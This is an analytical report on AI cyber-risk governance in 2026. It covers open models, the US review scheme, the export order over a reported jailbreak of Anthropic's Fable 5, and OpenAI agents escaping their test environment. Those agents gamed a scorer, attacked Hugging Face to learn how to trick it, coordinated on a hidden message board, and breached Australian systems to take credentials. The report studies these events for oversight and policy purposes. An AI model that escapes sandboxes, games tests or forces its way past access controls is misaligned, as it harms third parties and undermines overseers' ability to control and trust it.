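Hardening society protects against attackers whatever model they use. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. The burden falls on organisations that must test, install and sometimes undo these updates. Hardening is also a poor defence against some other dangers. If open models began helping people make biological weapons, vaccines and stockpiles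 would take far longer to prepare than a software patch.

The dispute over restrictions depends partly on how much harm open models have done. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, wrote in the early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" undersold the expense and turbulence ahead.

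As Lambert says, warnings of disaster have not come true so far. But a few weeks without one after a release are weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, because attackers need time to build tools around a model. The NCSC has since linked a rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap open models.

### Who needs open models

Defenders use these models too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). This is the company's own count and does not show how many have been fixed. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also argued for giving advanced tools to open-source developers and small security teams, not just the few organisations with access to closed models.

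The lower cost of open models strengthens that argument. In July, AISI estimated that a long cyber-range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hospital can also run an open model on its own machines, without sending details of its network elsewhere. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

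A state without a frontier lab benefits from open models because nobody can recall them. European institutions had to wait for Anthropic to let them use Mythos, and the US government's June ban showed that a foreign government could cut off a hosted model overnight. A ministry with its own copy of GLM-5.3 can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government does.

The leading open models are Chinese, however, so such a state exchanges one dependence for another. It can keep the copy it has, but Chinese companies, and perhaps their government, will decide whether it gets the next version. Running the model locally keeps data from reaching its developer, but does not show that the model is trustworthy. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a serious fault in an agent with access to a government network.

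American open models are an alternative, but Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the best closed models. China's lead may not last. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data needed to compete at the frontier. If Hamal is right, defenders will have longer to adapt, and states that rely on open models will wait longer for good ones.

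## The United States in 2026: a voluntary review scheme and an 18-day export order

American companies run many of the leading closed models on their own servers, so the US government can order them to withdraw those models. On 2 June 2026 the government announced a scheme for developers to volunteer their models for review. Ten days later it used export control, a much older power, in a way that made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide.

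### From Mythos Preview to the order of 2 June

The Trump administration had long opposed regulating AI developers but began to change course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Officials warned bank executives about the model. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", Just Security reported. Companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

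The White House drafted an executive order (a presidential instruction to federal agencies) under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. The White House had already invited AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, mentions reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", had raised concerns. Just Security said the worry was that the order would slow American companies in their race with China.

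Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. The big difference, according to the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, was that a 90-day period had been cut to 30 days. The commentary called this probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle.

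Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, as British and American officials later showed by publishing findings on Kimi K3 a week after its launch. But thirty days is too short to build a demanding new test, since AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

### How the voluntary scheme works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA.

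A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. These partners get the model early to help make critical infrastructure more secure. A model like Mythos Preview would therefore go to the government first, then to a group like Glasswing's, and later, if at all, to the public.

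The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to another Just Security article, Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement through this order anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. The order also gives no one new rights to enforce in court, so a company could not use it to challenge the NSA's judgement.

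Trump's order also gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which patches should come first. CISA had the same deadline to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which Glasswing had mostly reached late, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the order provided no new money. It directed officials to look for existing grants and widen the hiring routes for cyber specialists.

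The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA would both set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch its errors. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, since other agencies help design the benchmarks. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, and it wants public criteria for trusted partners. It concedes that an extra assessor would take time, which would matter in a window of only 30 days.

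### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, before any of these deadlines, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected Glasswing partners.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, US officials, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.

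Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of them. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic. A source close to the company said officials gave no details in the first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

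At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

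In export law, a foreign person is broadly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter therefore covered a French programmer in Paris, a Canadian working in Texas on a temporary visa, and many of Anthropic's own researchers. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect at once, so the company disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

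### What officials knew

Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

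Officials had also told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order, according to Fox Business. They thought Anthropic, which campaigned for AI safety, had dismissed a safety warning. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic's side denied that it had refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been reachable. An official said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

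The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write code demonstrating the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

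These results suggest that Amazon's examples posed little extra danger. They do not show how much more the technique could have unlocked, because a flaw that weak models can exploit is not a test of what a strong model can do. Anthropic, whose product was at stake, also ran the comparison itself. But officials have published no evidence for the broader claim that the workaround opened up everything. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who reviewed the findings thought Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

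The government's own testers seem to have reached a similar view. By 30 June CAISI had tested both the original and improved safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials who had just heard Amazon's warning could reasonably have wanted a few days to check it, but it is harder to defend imposing a worldwide licence requirement with no end date before anyone had shown that the jailbreak gave attackers something new.

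The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether the order was a safety decision or an attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked.

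An agreed measure of severity would have made that easier. Anthropic has since proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools would, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort those attacks then take, and how easily others could learn the technique.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic wants the scores to guide developers' own responses. Governments could also use them as a trigger, if officials decided beforehand what score would justify an order.

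### Is using a model an export?

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from people who might use them against the country. Under American rules, revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export. An example is an engineer in California showing controlled designs to a colleague from abroad.

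The Commerce Department can impose such controls quickly and without public consultation by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* described the method as familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

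The main legal doubt is whether a user of Fable 5 receives any controlled technology. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered it.

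Another doubt is that the regulation Lutnick cited deals with exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

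The government could reply that access amounts to release because rivals can use a model's answers for distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to the treatment of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

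Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyber-attack, could meet that definition. This would justify controlling dangerous answers. To ban all use by foreigners, including for help with a tax form, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

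Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew it a week later.

### Whom the order cut off

The order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had chosen because they defended important software. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that a measure aimed at attackers had hurt defenders. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost much less, since they could have used other models to get the help that Amazon demonstrated.

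The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein pointed out that even a narrower control on the model's weights would have covered them.

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for one, according to a New York Post story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). It also said White House officials were negotiating with Anthropic, and one senior official thought they could work out a solution directly with Amodei. "We can't have frontier models running amok," a source briefed on the matter told the paper. Around the same time, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the White House was then restricting their access to frontier models.

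*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the episode as part of a wider shift in which access to frontier models is decided by national-security officials rather than through open politics. Stefanie Kam, a security scholar in Singapore, warned that sweeping controls could push innovation offshore while China advanced, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

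### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes him citing "significant progress" in the talks. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if the government trusts the users more than the safeguards. But the partners were all American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, so Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait.

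The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol for only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found that the model did not reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI called the limits a short-term step towards wider release. No export order backed the request, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products because, according to the government, it had resisted a similar request.

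The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. The classifier worked more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to Anthropic's security commitments, DW reported.

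Anthropic says it promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

These promises may be more valuable than fixing one jailbreak. But the government already had early access to Anthropic's models before June, and it got the new promises by withholding a product. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump's order had ruled out turning the review scheme into a compulsory approval process.

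| Date | The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| It begins | 9 June 2026, when Anthropic releases the model with the weakness in its safeguards |
| The developer or victim finds out | By 12 June, when officials call; the two sides disagree about how much they explain |
| A government learns of it | By 12 June, when Amazon has taken its concerns to the Treasury Secretary |
| The government acts | 12 June, when the Commerce Department sends its order |
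| Protection is in place | 12 June, when Anthropic disables both models; from 1 July the new classifier does the job |

The government could act this fast because one American company ran the model and the letter needed no consultation. The pre-release tests had not revealed Amazon's technique, and a 30-day review might have missed it too, because far more people can look for weaknesses once a model is released. Officials therefore needed a way to assess a jailbreak at short notice, and a list of defenders and allies who would keep their access during the assessment.

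Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein thought Congress would have to write standards if Washington wanted to switch frontier models on and off.

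### What the government built afterwards

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to Mayer Brown (2026). By then, it had begun to receive and rank reports of vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) promised patching at unprecedented speed but did not say how many flaws had been fixed. Gold Eagle may spare maintainers some work by reducing duplicate searches, but patching would still be the slow part.

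That week, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations got new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

The framework for reviewing models was due on 1 August, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested changes to a draft in late July, and officials went through the finished version with companies on 4 August. The White House did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only through people in or near those meetings.

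According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and they asked for models as close as possible to the finished product. Testing near-final models makes the results more relevant to the release but leaves less time to fix any problems.

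The framework exempts open models, although nobody can recall them once they are released. GLM-5.3, which came out ten days after the meeting, would have been outside the framework even if its developer were American. The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

Axios (2026) pointed out in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that smaller developers and allied governments had to guess at the rules because the framework was private. Critics told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that the government might be quietly choosing who got a head start in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators complained about an "unpredictable approach", citing both the Anthropic order and the request to OpenAI.

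The government has a case for classifying the benchmarks, since a published list of attack tasks would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. That does not explain why it also has to hide the procedure, the deadlines or the criteria for trusted partners. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that in September Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models. Whatever the reason, the US government lost a second opinion from a body that had helped test Fable 5.

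### Reviews since September, and who can carry them out

The launches since September show little about what federal reviewers have done. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after slowing the release to add safety tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also strengthened its protections because the model had reached the critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying customers were to follow within days. The most powerful hacking functions remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

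On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and let organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through its own verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because the benchmarks are classified and the framework is private, outsiders can learn only from officials or developers whether the NSA designated either company's model, how long agencies had it, and whether they asked for changes. By contrast, CAISI has published assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Chinese open models that the framework does not cover.

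The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The events of June support this, because a developer that declines a request now knows an export order may follow. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. Without these, developers face the pressure of licensing but lack its protections, and the public cannot see whether developers are meeting any standard.

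Much also depends on whether the agencies have enough people and computing power to test models. The executive order set no staffing level for testing and made all its tasks subject to available funds. It does not mention CAISI, the government's main testing body, and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the benchmarks and the framework. CISA, with a much smaller staff, must help design both while expanding its work for hospitals and utilities. Anthropic's offer of engineers and computing power would ease the shortage but make reviewers partly dependent on a company whose models they judge.

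## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face and Australian government systems

The American scheme reviews models shortly before their release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a research model that it never planned to release, so the scheme would not have required a review. Agents running mainly on that model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In September, Australia's government learned that OpenAI's models had also entered some of its systems three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not directed the agents at either victim.

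### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test built on flawed programs. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and began attacking Hugging Face around 10 July. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

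METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents coordinated. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already given to selected customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

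The agents were trying to get a better test score. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without solving it. In case the automatic scorer rejected answers obtained by cheating, they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

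Difficult tasks seem to have made the cheating worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains the limits of this evidence in a summary with the same title as the METR report. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But they looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well its safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and how well OpenAI had investigated it. Outsiders have therefore checked the agents' actions much more closely than OpenAI's.

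### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and on 16 July it announced that autonomous AI agents had carried it out. It did not yet know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials on its own network, where agents had by then gained control of a group of research computers. Staff began to stop the tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found during their investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

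The company could have found out much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents overloaded a shared internal service and took it offline. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. Those in charge of the repair did not realise that the agents had a message board. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

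OpenAI's technical report also says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had the technology to catch the attack but had not applied it to the models most likely to need it. Testers may have to switch off a model's refusals to measure its full hacking ability, but they can leave the monitoring on.

OpenAI's account of these days mentions no notice to any government before the public announcement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two representatives introduced a bill in Congress on 23 July to let the government order the shutdown of powerful models, but that their draft was dated three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules might not have covered the unreleased model.

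By the time officials could have learned whose agents these were, Hugging Face had revoked the credentials and OpenAI was stopping the tests. A government could still have asked OpenAI whether its agents had broken into anything else, and set a deadline for the answer. OpenAI started looking on its own initiative and found that its agents had also been inside Australian government systems.

### Pauses in training and a lawsuit

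OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after another research model gained limited internet access. This time the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI had spent the two months since July strengthening its controls, and a model still got past them, though the company responded faster and more broadly the second time.

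California sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company's announcement. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website with figures on matters such as spending. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model with research questions like those users might ask. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

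The model had trouble finding the answer. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way past the public part of the Medicare portal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had been blocked repeatedly and "didn't accept no for an answer".

OpenAI has identified four Australian systems that its models reached.

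| System | What OpenAI says its models did there | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health's reporting system | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results | 10 September |
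| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved settings, system logs and website data through a public crime map | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved statistics that appear to have been public; attempts to get past access controls failed | 24 September |

OpenAI says its models did not access the records of individual patients or crimes in any of these systems. Prime Minister Albanese said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information and had found no wider compromise of Services Australia's network (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has published the agent's activity logs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports, so outsiders cannot check either statement.

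On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. Its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency should replace stolen credentials at once, but the email gave Services Australia no reason to do so.

It is also unclear what the model changed. The email mentioned a small test file the model had created on the server, while Albanese spoke of files written to an internal server. The Record examined archived versions of the portal and suggested a more innocent explanation. The portal had allowed guest access since an upgrade in March 2025, and the files might have been chart images that it produced whenever anyone asked for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, told The Record it was "still unclear"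 whether the episode was a hack.

However, The Record published its analysis before OpenAI apologized. Running commands and retrieving credentials and source code are hard to describe as ordinary guest use. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate what its model did, so its later account is probably closer to the truth, at least about how far the model got.

There may be more cases. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases in its continuing review. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe of its kind that the company has found so far.

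### Reconstructing the delay

In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. In December, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence of events, in some places to the minute.

The agent got into the portal around 4 to 5am on 19 June in Canberra, which was late morning on 18 June in California. This explains why Albanese and many news reports gave the earlier date. The Hugging Face attack prompted a review of past training and evaluation runs, during which OpenAI's security team recorded the incident internally, no later than 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, Canberra time, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs.

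A member of the agency's security team saw the email at 2.12pm on 11 September. Staff began checking the reported flaw on Monday 14 September, confirmed it on the 15th and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) the same day. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, and Albanese told the public on the 24th.

| Part of the delay | Australian dates | Days | Share |
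|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | 56% |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | 30% |
| The government has the email but has not told the public | 10 to 24 September | 14 | 14% |
| Total | 19 June to 24 September | 97 | 100% |

Press reports put the time from the intrusion to the email at 84 days, but they use the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. The date OpenAI first noticed the intrusion is less certain. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest, but someone there could have noticed it earlier. If that happened a week earlier, the intrusion went unnoticed for 47 days and OpenAI held the finding for 36.

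### What preparation could have shortened

The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for 54 days, the largest part of the delay, and was found partly by luck. OpenAI reviewed its old runs only because of the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had detected. Without that attack, the intrusion might have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's records for much longer.

Cutting the model off from the internet would have prevented the intrusion but defeated the purpose of an exercise in online research. OpenAI needed software to monitor what the model did on other people's websites, and someone able to stop the model. It has since expanded its monitoring and introduced controls on live internet access. If these changes work as intended, they could cut the delay from weeks to hours, though the September pause gives some reason for doubt.

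Services Australia did not notice the intrusion either. It found out 84 days later, when its staff read the email. That is six times Mandiant's overall median detection time for 2025, though below its median for espionage. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said the main lesson was how long both sides had taken to detect the intrusion.

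The government had some control over this part of the delay. It could not monitor a model on OpenAI's computers in America, but it could watch its own server for strange commands and search its public websites for flaws, as Britain did with its own code. A criminal could have found the same weakness, which remained open for at least 87 days after the agent used it, until repairs were under way on 14 September.

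OpenAI says it then waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give each agency a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A few days of checking would have been reasonable, since false alarms waste the time of people who have real flaws to fix. But the email OpenAI sent after four weeks was neither detailed nor reliable. It had only five paragraphs, and what it said about credentials conflicts with the company's later account.

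Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" and that emailing a public mailbox was unacceptable. Earlier in September, Altman had met Richard Marles, who was later acting prime minister during Albanese's trip to New York. Marles said Altman had not mentioned the incident, though Altman may not have known about it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Kobie (2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) that the company had notified the affected organisations and was giving them technical information.

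A duty to report within three days would have cut the 29-day delay by 26 days. The duty would have to define when the three days begin, since OpenAI waited for an investigation to finish before reporting. It would also have to define an incident. OpenAI told the Institute of Health and Welfare last because it judged that the activity there did not meet its threshold for disclosure. OpenAI set that threshold itself and did not disclose it in its apology.

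An agreed contact would also have helped. OpenAI could have telephoned ASD, which handles serious cyber incidents and would have known whom to alert at Services Australia. The public inbox was the right place for an independent researcher to report a flaw, but a company whose own model had broken into a government server should have had a more direct way to report it.

The last 14 days passed inside government, which had the most power to shorten them. Nobody saw the email for 35 and a half hours. Staff were supposed to check the inbox once a day, but they seem not to have done so. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security centre, but its analysts first appear in the published timeline on the night of 14 September, after a weekend had passed.

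The news also spread slowly between agencies. ASD heard after five days. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard after nine, so the government's AI specialists could not help during the first week. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 12 days later. A call on the first day might have revealed that the email was incomplete.

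Some of this time was well used. Albanese said that officials had spent it establishing the facts, and repairs had begun ten days before the public heard about the breach. Telling the public sooner would not have sped up the repairs. But in the messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and a plan agreed in advance would have settled who should speak first.

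Repairs began on 14 September. They would have begun on about 17 August, four weeks earlier, if OpenAI had been required to report within three days of 12 August, a duty officer had read the message within a day, and repairs had started the day after. Neither side would have needed a better AI model or a new agency to do this. Better monitoring might have saved another 54 days, but it is more expensive and less certain to work.

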